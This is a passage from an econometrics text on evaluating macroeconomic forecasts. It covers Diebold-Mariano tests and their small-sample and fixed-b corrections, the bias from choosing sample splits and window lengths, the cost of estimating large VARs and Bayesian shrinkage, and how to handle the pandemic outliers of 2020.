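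The economist has to estimate S from the same forty loss differentials, and the estimate tends to be too small. The formula measures each differential from the sample mean, which is closer to the data than the true mean is, so the estimated covariances are too low. When S is 4γ₀, the estimate is about 17 per cent too low on average, which makes the Diebold-Mariano statistic about 10 per cent too large. The estimate also varies widely between samples and can be negative. For example, a variance of 1 and estimated covariances of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 give an S of −0.2, and the standard error can't be calculated. Harvey and colleagues found that negative estimates are frequent for forecasts several periods ahead in samples of realistic size.

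### Corrections for small samples

A widely cited correction comes from Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*. It multiplies the statistic by

√{[P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P] / P}

and takes the critical value from Student's t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. With P = 40 and h = 4 the multiplier is 0.91, which offsets the 17 per cent shortfall in S. The 5 per cent critical value rises only from 1.96 to 2.02, because 39 degrees of freedom are what forty independent observations would provide. The correction therefore removes most of the average bias but makes little allowance for the noise in the estimated covariances.

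Fixed-smoothing tests do allow for that noise. A common version gives the covariance at a lag of j quarters a weight of 1 − j/M, where M is the bandwidth, and ignores covariances from M quarters onwards. The declining weights ensure that the estimate of S is never negative. One standard rule sets M to 4 when P is 40. In the example where S is 4γ₀, that rule would give an estimate of only 2.75γ₀ even if the economist knew the covariances exactly, because it puts too little weight on them. A bandwidth of 9 would give 3.44γ₀.

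The drawback of a wider bandwidth is that it brings in more covariances, each with its own estimation error. Conventional theory treats this error as negligible, on the assumption that M becomes a vanishing fraction of P as the sample grows. In 2005 Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang instead held the fraction b = M/P constant, so that the noise never disappears, and worked out how the test statistic behaves. For the declining weights above, the 5 per cent critical value of this "fixed-b" test is approximately

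1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³

With M = 9 and P = 40, b = M/P is 0.225 and the critical value is 2.64. This is larger than the normal critical value because the standard error is itself an estimate, which is also why Student's t distribution has wider tails than the normal.

Other fixed-smoothing tests estimate S from the cycles in the loss differentials and use t distributions with few degrees of freedom. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, showed that the theory covers survey forecasts as well as models re-estimated on a rolling window of fixed length. Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller proposed a simpler test that avoids estimating S. The economist divides the forty quarters into, say, five blocks of eight, averages the loss differential within each block, and runs an ordinary t-test on the five averages, using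 a critical value of 2.78.

### Rejection rates for equally accurate forecasts

*ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) documents a software package for these tests and uses simulations to compare nine versions of them. In the main design, the target fluctuates around a small constant mean, and the effect of each surprise fades over h quarters. One forecast is always zero, and the other is the average of the latest R observations. Shin and Schor set the mean so that ignoring it reduces accuracy exactly as much as estimating it does. The same balance made the two inflation models in the last section equally accurate with a window of sixty quarters.

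The simulations covered horizons of 1, 3 and 12, four window lengths from 25 to 175, and five evaluation sample sizes from 25 to 1,000, with 5,000 datasets for each combination. The table gives the average rejection rate across the four window lengths for tests at the 5 per cent level.

| Test | P = 75, h = 1 | P = 75, h = 3 | P = 75, h = 12 | P = 1,000, h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold-Mariano | 0.047 | 0.061 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
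| With the 1997 correction | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.108 | 0.037 |
| Narrow bandwidth, normal critical values | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.127 | 0.055 |
| Wide bandwidth, normal critical values | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.118 | 0.050 |
| Wide bandwidth, fixed-b critical values | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.038 |

With 75 forecasts at a horizon of twelve quarters, the original test rejects a true null hypothesis more than three times as often as it should. Seventy-five quarters contain only six non-overlapping twelve-quarter periods. The 1997 correction removes about half of the excess rejections, and the fixed-b test removes nearly all of them. Simulation noise in these average rejection rates is a few tenths of a percentage point.

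The last two rows of the table use the same statistic and differ only in their critical values. Widening the bandwidth without changing the critical values made the test worse at the two shorter horizons, so an economist needs to change both.

Shin and Schor also ran a second design in which the loss differentials are correlated over only h − 1 quarters, as the original test assumes. At P = 75 and h = 12, the original test still rejected at a rate of 0.155, against 0.048 for the fixed-b test. Noise in the estimated covariances is therefore enough to cause over-rejection, even when the formula includes the right covariances. The fixed-b test also rejected too often in the main design when there were only 25 forecasts at a horizon of twelve quarters, at a rate of about 0.08, compared with 0.13 for the corrected test and 0.35 for the original.

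### What a non-rejection means

A test with the right size may still have little power. To compare tests fairly, Shin and Schor reset each critical value so that the test rejected a true null hypothesis exactly 5 per cent of the time, and then applied it to forecasts that differed in accuracy. At a horizon of one quarter, this size-corrected power was only about 0.09 to 0.13 with 75 forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts it was mostly 0.75 to 0.81, although the block tests had less power, 0.19 with two blocks and 0.71 with ten. With 75 forecasts, the fixed-b test had more power than the original test, 0.127 against 0.086, so its better control of size did not reduce its power here.

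The gap that these tests so often missed was modest. The design implies that the less accurate forecast had an MSFE about 3 per cent higher than the other. Economists often deal with gaps of this size. In Stata's example, the VAR led the autoregression by less than 2 per cent over 55 quarters.

Suppose an economist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that two forecasts are equally accurate and a 50 per cent chance that they differ by this much. A test with a size of 0.05 and a power of 0.10 will fail to reject 95 per cent of the time if the forecasts are equally accurate and 90 per cent of the time if they differ. A non-rejection therefore raises the probability of equal accuracy to just 51 per cent, compared with 83 per cent if the power were 0.80. Low power also makes a rejection weaker evidence. With a power of 0.10, a rejection raises the probability of a real difference to only 67 per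 cent.

Larger gaps in accuracy are easier to detect, but ninety quarters can still be too few. Shin and Schor recomputed an earlier comparison between an autoregression and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs quarterly. Between 1985 and 2007, the survey's RMSE for US output growth one quarter ahead was 7.5 per cent lower than the autoregression's, so its MSFE was about 14 per cent lower. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the forecasts were equally accurate, was 0.44. The data are compatible with the survey having no advantage and also with it having a substantial one.

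Persistent loss differentials reduce power further. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) uses a constant forecast of 2 per cent as one benchmark for an autoregressive forecast of euro area inflation. If inflation stays well above 2 per cent for several years, the constant forecast makes similar errors every quarter, and the whole episode provides little more information than one observation. The test failed to reject equal accuracy between the two forecasts, even at short horizons where the autoregression was more accurate. A good forecast can therefore be harder to distinguish from a poor benchmark than from a rival that is nearly as good.

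If the persistence is too strong for the length of the sample, the test also begins to reject true hypotheses, even with fixed-smoothing critical values. Coroneo and Iacone suggest testing the loss differential for a unit root first. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu describe a related loss of power when the relative accuracy of two forecasts changes over time. The standard test treats changes in the average loss differential as noise, which inflates its estimate of S.

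### Forty quarters of survey nowcasts

Shin and Schor apply the tests to a real sample of forty quarters, from 2007 through 2016. They compare the survey's nowcast (its forecast for the current quarter) of US output growth with a no-change forecast. The survey had the lower MSFE, so all the statistics below are positive. Each test's critical values come from the distribution it uses.

| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value | 10% critical value |
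|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold-Mariano | 2.79 | 1.96 | 1.64 |
| With the 1997 correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | 1.68 |
| Narrow bandwidth, normal | 2.24 | 1.96 | 1.64 |
| Wide bandwidth, fixed-b | 2.26 | 2.64 | 2.15 |
| Cosine-based estimate of S | 1.83 | 2.78 | 2.13 |
| Periodogram-based estimate of S | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.94 |
| Five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | 2.13 |

All seven tests use the same forty loss differentials, but only the three standard tests, and none of the four alternatives, reject equal accuracy at the 5 per cent level. The p-values range from 0.005 for the original test to 0.14 for the cosine-based one.

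Shin and Schor suspect that size distortion explains the standard rejections, and they recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing results. Their simulations support this only in part, because the original test was close to its nominal size at a horizon of one quarter, even with small samples. The test statistics provide a better reason to rely on the fixed-smoothing results. For a nowcast, the original test assumes that the loss differentials are uncorrelated and uses only their variance. The narrow-bandwidth test includes some covariances, which raises the estimate of S by about 55 per cent. This suggests that the differentials are positively correlated even though the forecasts do not overlap. A recession could cause this if the no-change forecast missed badly for several quarters in a row.

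The evidence for the survey is weaker than the original test implies, but three of the four alternative tests still reject at the 10 per cent level. The fixed-b result implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true gap in MSFE of −0.17 to 2.17 times the measured gap. The survey may therefore have been slightly worse than the no-change forecast, or its advantage may have been about twice as large as measured.

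The result of the fixed-b test can depend on the bandwidth. For the nowcast, the test rejects at the 5 per cent level with M set to 1, 2 or 3, but not at the default of 9 or at any larger value that Shin and Schor tried. For unemployment four quarters ahead between 1987 and 1996, it rejects at every bandwidth they tried. An economist who chose the bandwidth after seeing the nowcast results could have reported either conclusion.

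### Searching for a favourable split date

The date that divides the estimation sample from the evaluation sample offers the same freedom. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, considered a researcher who compares nested models with an expanding window, tries every split between 10 and 90 per cent of the sample, and reports the one with the smallest p-value. With 100 quarters, this means starting the forecasts anywhere between quarter 10 and quarter 90. They simulated 10,000 samples in which the extra predictors were useless:

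| Extra predictors | Rejection rate at nominal 1% | At nominal 5% | At nominal 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 17.2% | 31.2% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 22.0% | 38.0% |

If the tests at 81 possible split dates were independent, at least one would falsely reject at the 5 per cent level 98 per cent of the time. The actual rate is much lower because the evaluation samples overlap heavily. But with one useless predictor, even trying only the splits between 80 and 90 per cent of the sample produces a false rejection more than 10 per cent of the time.

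False rejections are most common at late split dates, which leave a short evaluation sample, and power is greatest at early ones. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that the signal from a useful predictor is proportional to the square root of the share of data held back, so holding back 20 per cent instead of 80 per cent halves it. An impressive result from the last ten quarters of a long dataset is therefore suspect, particularly if earlier split dates were available. For a large VAR, however, a very early split leaves too few quarters to estimate the coefficients.

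Their remedy is to calculate the p-value at every split and compare the smallest one with a stricter threshold. For the result to be significant at the 5 per cent level, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3 per cent with one extra predictor and below 1.1 per cent with two.

An application to monthly US inflation illustrates the problem. The benchmark is an autoregression with two lags, and the larger model adds four common factors that summarise the movements of 131 economic series. When the evaluation started in the mid-1970s, the p-value for the comparison of the two models was close to 1. It fell below 0.10 for start dates in the early 1980s and reached a minimum of about 0.02. A researcher who looked only at the most favourable start date would have concluded that the factors helped, but the result is not significant at the 5 per cent level after adjusting for the search over start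 dates. In a similar exercise for US stock returns, the evidence for the dividend yield as a predictor remained significant after the adjustment.

### Searching over window lengths

With a rolling window, the researcher also chooses how many observations to use for estimation. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, simulated samples of 200 observations in which the null hypothesis was true. A researcher who tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and kept the most favourable result rejected it at the nominal 5 per cent level in 20 per cent of samples when comparing nested models, and in 17.5 per cent when comparing non-nested ones. For a test of whether a single model's forecast errors were predictable, the rate was 25 per cent. Trying just five window lengths raised the rates to between 13 and 14.5 per cent, and over-rejection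 also occurs in large samples.

Testing a single window has a different weakness, because it may miss a relationship that held for only part of the sample. In another simulation, an extra predictor was useful for the first 80 observations and useless for the other 120. A test with a window of 20 observations detected it 92.5 per cent of the time, and a test with a window of 80 only 23 per cent. Fixing the window at 80 in advance would have avoided false positives but usually missed the predictor.

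Rossi and Inoue therefore calculate the statistic for every window in a range and raise the critical value to account for the search. For non-nested models and windows between 15 and 85 per cent of the sample, the critical value for the largest statistic is 2.75 instead of 1.96. They also offer a test based on the average statistic across windows. In the simulation with the short-lived predictor, the test based on the largest statistic detected the predictor 93.5 per cent of the time, and the test based on the average detected it 65 per cent of the time.

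The adjustment can also strengthen a finding. With a 120-month window, a model based on interest rate differences showed evidence of predicting the exchange rates of two of eight currencies. The adjusted test showed such evidence for six, mostly from shorter windows.

These tests need more data than many macroeconomists have. For non-nested models and forecasts four periods ahead, the adjusted test almost never rejected a true null hypothesis in samples of 50 observations, although it should have done so 5 per cent of the time. A test that rejects this rarely will also miss most real differences.

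Changing the window can also change the hypothesis. Under Giacomini and White's definition, a method's accuracy depends partly on the error in its estimated coefficients, so two methods that are equally accurate with a window of sixty quarters will generally differ with a window of forty. For this case, Rossi and Inoue use the smallest statistic across the windows and reject equal accuracy only if it exceeds the usual critical value. A rejection then implies that no window in the range makes the two methods equally accurate.

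### Fixing the choices in advance

The practical rule is to fix the split date before looking at any forecast errors, or else to report the results for every reasonable split. The same rule applies to the window length, the horizons, the loss function, and the test and its bandwidth. An economist who reports all the splits can plot the test statistic against the date of the first forecast to show whether the result depends on a few start dates. The economist can also compare the best result with a critical value that accounts for the search across splits.

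Fixing the split in advance is less of a safeguard when researchers already know the history. An economist who now starts an evaluation in 2007 knows that a financial crisis followed and may have designed the model with it in mind. Taking the split from earlier studies removes the individual choice, but Hansen and Timmermann point out that researchers as a group may have tried many splits, and that the results may have influenced which ones later studies use.

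## Evidence from historical data on estimation windows and model size

An economist who fixes the estimation window and variables in advance must decide how long the window should be and which variables to include. A longer window makes the coefficient estimates less noisy but may include data from before the economy changed. A larger model may capture a useful relationship but has more coefficients to estimate. The best choice depends on how often and how much macroeconomic relationships shift, so economists have compared windows and models on several decades of past data.

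### Outdated data or noisy estimates

Suppose a series fluctuates independently around its mean with a variance of 1, and the mean rose by δ standard deviations 20 quarters ago. An economist with 100 quarters of data wants to estimate the current mean. The average of the last 20 quarters is unbiased and has a variance of 1/20, so its expected squared error is 0.05. The average of all 100 quarters has a variance of only 1/100, but 80 of those quarters predate the shift, which makes the estimate too low by 0.8δ on average. Its expected squared error is

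0.64δ² + 0.01

After a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, the full sample's error is 0.17, more than three times that of the short window. After a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, its error is only 0.036, so the full sample is better.

| Shift (standard deviations) | All 100 quarters | Last 60 | Last 20 | Average of the all-data and last-20 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
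| 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| 1.0 | 0.650 | 0.461 | 0.050 | 0.180 |

A window of 60 quarters gives little protection soon after a large shift, because 40 of its quarters are still from before it.

The full sample and the last 20 quarters are equally good when the shift is 0.25 standard deviations. The difference between the average of the last 20 quarters and the average of the 80 before them also has a standard error of 0.25 standard deviations, so a shift just large enough to justify discarding the old data is hard to detect. Even if the date of the shift were known, a 5 per cent test would detect it only 17 per cent of the time. It would detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations 52 per cent of the time.

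Persistent data favour longer windows. If 70 per cent of each quarter's gap from the mean carries over into the next, twenty quarters contain much less information than twenty independent ones. The break-even shift then rises to about 0.54 standard deviations of the series.

The last column of the table averages the two estimates, which avoids having to choose between them. The average has half the bias of the full-sample estimate and a variance of 0.02. It is more accurate than either estimate alone for shifts between about 0.14 and 0.43 standard deviations, and for larger shifts it avoids most of the full-sample estimate's error. Clark and McCracken developed this idea for forecasts from expanding and rolling windows in *Improving forecast accuracy by combining recursive and rolling forecasts*.

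### The cost of more variables

In a VAR, each equation has many coefficients, and discarding old data makes all of them noisier. A VAR with seven variables and two lags has 7 constants and 2 × 49 lag coefficients, or 105 in total, as Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013) point out in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*

Least squares estimates each equation separately, so the cost depends on the number of coefficients per equation, k, and the number of usable observations, n. If the predictors are normal and independent over time, estimating the coefficients multiplies the MSFE of a one-quarter forecast by

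(1 + 1/n)(n − 2)/(n − k − 1)

compared with knowing them. A VAR's predictors are correlated over time, so the figures below are approximate.

| Model | Coefficients in total | Per equation | Added MSFE, n = 80 | Added MSFE, n = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, 2 lags | 3 | 3 | 4% | 2% |
| VAR, 3 variables, 2 lags | 21 | 7 | 10% | 5% |
| VAR, 7 variables, 2 lags | 105 | 15 | 23% | 10% |
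| VAR, 10 variables, 4 lags | 410 | 41 | 108% | 35% |
| VAR, 20 variables, 4 lags | 1,620 | 81 | cannot estimate | 104% |

With 80 observations, estimation error adds 10 per cent to the forecast error variance in a three-variable model and 23 per cent in a seven-variable model. The four extra variables would have to reduce the variance of the surprises by 11 per cent to offset this increase.

### How shrinkage reduces the cost

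If the prior for a coefficient in a Bayesian VAR has a standard deviation of τ and the least-squares estimate has a standard error of s, the weight on the least-squares estimate is

τ² / (τ² + s²)

This formula treats each coefficient separately, whereas a full VAR also has to allow for correlations between the estimates.

The standard choice for macroeconomic VARs is the Minnesota prior, which assumes that a variable's own recent values matter most. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Forecasting with Small Macroeconomic VARs in the Presence of Instabilities*, used conventional settings for it. The prior standard deviation was 0.2 for a variable's own first lag and half that for the first lag of another variable with equally large surprises, and it fell in proportion to the lag. The prior value was zero for most coefficients, but one for the first own lags of inflation and the interest rate.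 With a standard error of 0.1 for every least-squares estimate, these settings give the following weights:

| Coefficient | Prior standard deviation | Weight on the least-squares estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Own first lag | 0.200 | 80% |
| Own fourth lag | 0.050 | 20% |
| Another variable's first lag | 0.100 | 50% |
| Another variable's fourth lag | 0.025 | 6% |

A least-squares coefficient of 0.2 on another variable's fourth lag shrinks to about 0.01.

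Shrinkage reduces noise but adds some bias. For example, the first lag of another variable has a weight of 50 per cent and a prior value of zero. If the true coefficient is 0.1, shrinkage halves the expected squared error of the estimate, from 0.01 to 0.005, but if the true coefficient is 0.3, shrinkage raises the error to 0.025. The prior therefore helps when most coefficients are close to their prior values, which is plausible for the distant lags of other variables.

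Larger systems need stronger shrinkage, and forecasters now often estimate its strength from the data. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, do this for a VAR with 20 quarterly US series and four lags, using separate settings for overall shrinkage and for shrinkage of other variables' lags. Most of the large coefficients among the 1,600 estimated lag coefficients are on each variable's own lags, especially the first. The prior favours this pattern, so it only partly reflects the economy.

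### A comparison of 86 methods for small VARs

Clark and McCracken tested many ways of dealing with unstable relationships. They built 18 three-variable VARs from three measures of output, three of inflation and two short-term interest rates. They applied 86 methods to each VAR to forecast US data from 1970 to 2005 at horizons of up to about a year, using the figures available at each date.

The benchmarks used only each variable's own past. The output benchmark was a two-lag autoregression. The benchmark for inflation and interest rates modeled the quarterly change with a single moving-average coefficient, so the latest surprise affects the next change. For inflation, that coefficient was estimated on only the last 40 quarters, which would be a very short window for a VAR.

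Averages of forecasts were the most accurate. In a detailed comparison of 27 methods, the best was an equally weighted average of the benchmark forecast and a forecast from a four-lag VAR, with inflation and the interest rate expressed as deviations from a slowly moving inflation trend. Its RMSE was 5.7 per cent below the benchmark's on average. A four-lag VAR estimated by least squares had an RMSE 3.0 per cent above the benchmark's, and shrinkage reduced this to 1.2 per cent. About two thirds of the VAR methods were less accurate than the benchmark.

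In every case in the detailed comparison, a VAR estimated on the rolling window of 60 quarters was less accurate on average than the same VAR estimated on an expanding window. The number of coefficients is a likely reason. Each equation of a three-variable VAR with four lags has 13 coefficients, and by the formula above, estimating them adds 28 per cent to the MSFE with 60 observations but only 10 per cent with 140. Dropping the old data would therefore make sense only if including them raised the MSFE by more than about 16 per cent.

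Discounted least squares, which keeps all the data but gives less weight to older quarters, was also among the worst methods. In the inflation and interest rate equations, each quarter had 95 per cent of the weight of the one after it. With these weights, an estimated mean is about as noisy as one from 39 equally weighted quarters. The method's RMSE was on average about 15 per cent above the benchmark's. Intercept correction, which adds the average of the last four residuals to the forecast, had a similar result. Clark and McCracken acknowledge that different settings might improve both methods. They also tried only one rolling window length, 60 quarters, so their results are evidence against windows of that length for VARs of this size but not much use for judging windows of 100 quarters or more.

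The case for averaging is stronger because averaging performed well in two very different periods. Clark and McCracken ranked all 86 methods separately for 1970–84 and 1985–2005, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.58. One VAR that allowed for breaks in its constants beat the benchmark by as much as 25 per cent in one-year forecasts of the output gap in the first period, but in the second its RMSE for one-year output forecasts was as much as 60 per cent above the benchmark's. Of the four methods with an average rank better than 20 in the first period, only two did as well in the second, and both were averages that included the benchmark forecast. A method's in-sample fit had little relation to its forecast accuracy.

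Coefficient noise can distort forecasts far more at long horizons. In the third quarter of 1981, the largest eigenvalue of a four-lag VAR was 1.031, so its forecasts moved away from the mean. An eigenvalue of that size multiplies a gap from the mean by 3.4 over 40 quarters, and the model forecast inflation of 34.2 per cent ten years ahead. Ordinary Bayesian shrinkage did not reliably prevent such forecasts. Models of the change in inflation, or of its gap from a trend, gave much steadier forecasts. Moving from an expanding to a rolling window made the long-run forecasts of a Bayesian VAR in changes more volatile.

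### Direct and iterated forecasts for 170 series

The choice between direct and iterated forecasts involves a similar trade-off, since the direct method is more robust but its coefficients are estimated less precisely. Marcellino and colleagues compared the two methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, using expanding windows and, for most series, forecasts starting in 1979. They also drew 2,000 random pairs of series from different categories and forecast each pair with a two-variable VAR.

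The table gives the average ratio of the direct forecast's MSFE to the iterated forecast's. A ratio above 1 favours iteration.

| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One series, 4 lags | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Two series, 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| One series, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Two series, 12 lags | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.16 |

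Direct forecasts do worse relative to iterated ones as the horizon lengthens, and also when the model has more lags or a second variable, as one would expect if coefficient noise were the main source of the difference. Direct forecasts also improved slightly relative to iterated ones in the second half of the evaluation sample, when more data were available for estimation.

Prices, wages and money were an exception. For these 35 series, direct forecasts with four lags had an average MSFE 13 per cent below that of iterated ones at a horizon of 12 months. The advantage vanished with twelve lags. Four lags were too few for these series, and adding more worked about as well as switching to direct forecasts, so small models are not always better. Across all 170 series, the iterated forecasts with the best overall record used an information criterion to set the number of lags, up to twelve.

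### A structural model against VARs

A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model also limits the number of free coefficients, by deriving them from economic theory about how households, firms and the central bank behave. Gürkaynak and colleagues compared a widely used DSGE model by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters with autoregressions, a three-variable VAR, a seven-variable Bayesian VAR and other simple methods. They estimated each on rolling windows of 80 quarters and scored US forecasts from 1992 to 2007.

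No model was best throughout. For output growth, a simple autoregression was more accurate than the DSGE model one quarter ahead and less accurate at longer horizons, though neither difference was statistically significant. For inflation, the DSGE model was more accurate only at the shortest horizons, and the autoregression's advantage at some longer ones was significant. The rankings also changed within the 15 years.

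The seven-variable Bayesian VAR was rarely the best model, and the three-variable VAR without shrinkage usually beat it. This seems to conflict with Clark and McCracken's finding that shrinkage helps, but the priors differed. Clark and McCracken used a prior value of zero for the coefficient on output growth's own lag, while the Bayesian VAR in the DSGE comparison shrank its coefficients towards a random walk. A random walk describes output growth poorly, and the no-change forecast of growth was inaccurate. Gürkaynak and colleagues suggest that their random-walk prior may have hurt the Bayesian VAR, and they did not test a small Bayesian VAR.

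They also question how much of the evaluation was truly out of sample. Smets and Wouters designed their model to fit data up to about 2004, so its equations and priors reflect much of the history it was later used to forecast. In several comparisons, the model's relative accuracy worsened towards the end of the sample, after the period it was designed to fit. The evaluation stopped shortly before the financial crisis because the model had no financial or housing sector.

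### How the 2020 data distort coefficients and scores

The pandemic produced a few observations large enough to outweigh decades of data. US unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April 2020, about a hundred times its typical monthly change, as Lenza and Primiceri (2020) note in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*.

A one-lag autoregression shows how much two extreme quarters can change a coefficient. If growth is measured as a gap from its mean, the least-squares coefficient is the sum of the products of adjacent gaps divided by the sum of the squared earlier gaps. Suppose these sums are 30 and 60 after sixty quarters, so the coefficient is 0.5. Growth is then at its mean for one quarter, 30 points below it in the next, and 30 points above it in the third. The rebound adds −900 to the first sum and 900 to the second, which changes the coefficient to −870/960, or −0.91. The model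 now predicts that any gap will be followed by one nearly as large in the opposite direction.

An extreme quarter can affect an evaluation score both as an outturn and as a forecast origin. With the original coefficient of 0.5, a gap of −30 leads to a forecast of −15 for the next quarter. The outturn is +30, so the error is 45 points.

A single quarter like this can determine which model has the lower MSFE. Suppose model A's errors are 2 points in 39 quarters and 30 points in the fortieth, while model B's are 1.8 and 31. Model B's errors are 10 per cent smaller in 39 of the 40 quarters, but its MSFE is 27.2 against 26.4 for model A. The extreme quarter accounts for 85 per cent of model A's total squared error. Average absolute error reverses the ranking, with 2.53 for model B and 2.70 for model A. Someone who mainly needs forecasts for crises might still prefer model A, but one crisis quarter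 is weak evidence that model A will do better in the next crisis.

### Dropping, rescaling and robust volatility

The simplest treatment is to leave the extreme observations out of the estimation. Later periods in which they serve as predictors must also be left out. If growth in the autoregression example returned to its mean after the rebound, an economist who dropped only the rebound quarter would still have a quarter with a predictor of +30 and an outcome of zero. That quarter alone would reduce the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.03. In a VAR with 13 monthly lags, an extreme month remains among the predictors for more than a year.

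Automatic rules for removing outliers may not be enough. Marcellino and colleagues discarded values more than six interquartile ranges from the median, where the interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the data. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) examines a similar rule with a threshold of ten, in a method that summarises many US series in a single index. In one month of 2020, the rule removed 40 observations, but the index still fell enormously.

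Lenza and Primiceri keep the pandemic observations but give them less weight. Their model multiplies each month's surprises by a scale factor, sₜ, which is 1 until February 2020, has a separate estimated value in each of March, April and May, and then decays towards 1. Dividing both sides of each equation by sₜ returns the surprises to normal size, so standard methods can estimate the coefficients. In a monthly US VAR, the estimated factors for those three months were about 17, 70 and 20. An observation's weight is proportional to 1/sₜ², so April 2020 counted for about 1/4,900 of a normal month. In the autoregression example, a factor of 30 for the rebound quarter would leave the coefficient at 29/61, or 0.48.

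In Lenza and Primiceri's application, treating the pandemic months as ordinary data gave explosive and unreasonable results. Dropping them gave nearly the same coefficients as rescaling, but much narrower forecast densities. The rescaled model implies that large surprises will continue for some time. If the standard deviation of surprises is 20 times its normal level in May 2020, and the excess of this multiple over 1 shrinks by 20 per cent a month, the standard deviation is still 2.3 times normal a year later. The data available in 2020 could not test this rate of decay, which came from the prior. Lenza and Primiceri originally concluded that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they say only that it may underestimate it.

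Danilo Cascaldi-Garcia's *Pandemic Priors* covers the range between dropping the pandemic data and keeping them. It adds a separate term for each pandemic month, and a prior controls how much of that month's movement the term can absorb. Letting the terms absorb all the movement is equivalent to dropping the months. In his application, the best setting removed most, but not all, of the signal from those months.

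Both Cascaldi-Garcia's method and rescaling require the economist to specify when the unusual period began. Models with stochastic volatility instead let the variance of the surprises change throughout the sample. The usual version assumes that these changes persist, so one extreme month can widen the forecast densities for a long time. *Addressing COVID-19 outliers in BVARs with stochastic volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2024) adds a temporary component for isolated outliers. This made the densities much less sensitive to extreme observations than those of standard Bayesian VARs. The model also fitted the pandemic and earlier volatile periods best. In an earlier version, Carriero and colleagues (2021) warned that ignoring uncertainty about when outliers occur leads to strikingly narrow densities.

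### Out-of-sample results since the pandemic

In *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions*, Shang, Wang and Woźniak (2026) directly test several treatments by estimating 19 versions of a ten-variable US VAR on an expanding window. The first forecast origin is the end of 2020 and the data run to the third quarter of 2025, which gives 19 forecasts one quarter ahead and 16 four quarters ahead.

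The table shows ten of the versions, grouped by software package because the packages use different priors. Higher (less negative) log scores are better. The scaled error is the average absolute error relative to that of a simple benchmark, so lower is better. Some versions replace the normal distribution of the surprises with the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution.

| Package | Treatment of surprises | Log score, h = 1 | Log score, h = 4 | Scaled error, h = 4 |
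|---|---|---|---|---|
| bsvars | Constant variance, normal | −15.08 | −18.23 | 1.45 |
| bsvars | Constant variance, Student's t | −14.11 | −17.21 | 1.38 |
| bsvars | Stochastic volatility, normal | −13.21 | −17.11 | 1.39 |
| bsvars | Stochastic volatility, Student's t | −13.41 | −17.63 | 1.38 |
| bvars | Constant variance, normal | −17.13 | −19.40 | 1.55 |
| bvars | Constant variance, Student's t | −15.37 | −18.06 | 1.51 |
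| bvars | Stochastic volatility, normal | −15.07 | −18.25 | 1.53 |
| bvars | Stochastic volatility, Student's t | −15.32 | −18.15 | 1.51 |
| bsvarSIGNs | Constant variance, normal | −15.94 | −17.80 | 1.31 |
| bsvarSIGNs | Lenza-Primiceri rescaling | −16.19 | −18.76 | 1.39 |

In the first two packages, allowing for either extreme surprises or changing volatility clearly improved the density forecasts. Allowing for both was no better one quarter ahead. In all six pairs of stochastic volatility models that Shang and colleagues tested, the version with normally distributed surprises had the higher log score at that horizon.

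The Lenza-Primiceri rescaling did not improve the forecasts. At four quarters, its log score was 0.96 lower than that of the constant-variance model in the same package, and its point forecasts were less accurate. The constant-variance model had the lowest four-quarter scaled error of all 19 versions, which is surprising because it treats 2020 as ordinary data. However, the 16 overlapping forecasts cover only four separate years, which include an unusual rise and fall in inflation. The test also began after the most extreme quarters, so it provides little evidence of how the models would have performed during them.

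The prior seems to have mattered at least as much as the treatment of the pandemic. The constant-variance models in bvars and bsvarSIGNs both have normal surprises and use the same ten series, but their four-quarter scaled errors were 1.55 and 1.31. Changing the treatment of surprises within a package never made as large a difference.

Recent studies often score crises separately from normal times. Hiraki and colleagues estimated their 20-variable VAR on an expanding window that initially ended in 1999, and compared it with a standard large VAR with stochastic volatility. Their model summarises common movements in a few factors and lets volatility affect the forecast level of each variable. Versions of it forecast the federal funds rate, the main US policy interest rate, more accurately than the standard VAR during the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, but less accurately in normal times. An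 average over the whole sample would have hidden this reversal. However, each crisis period covers only eight quarters, and the main results focus on eight variables, some chosen partly because the model had done well on them.

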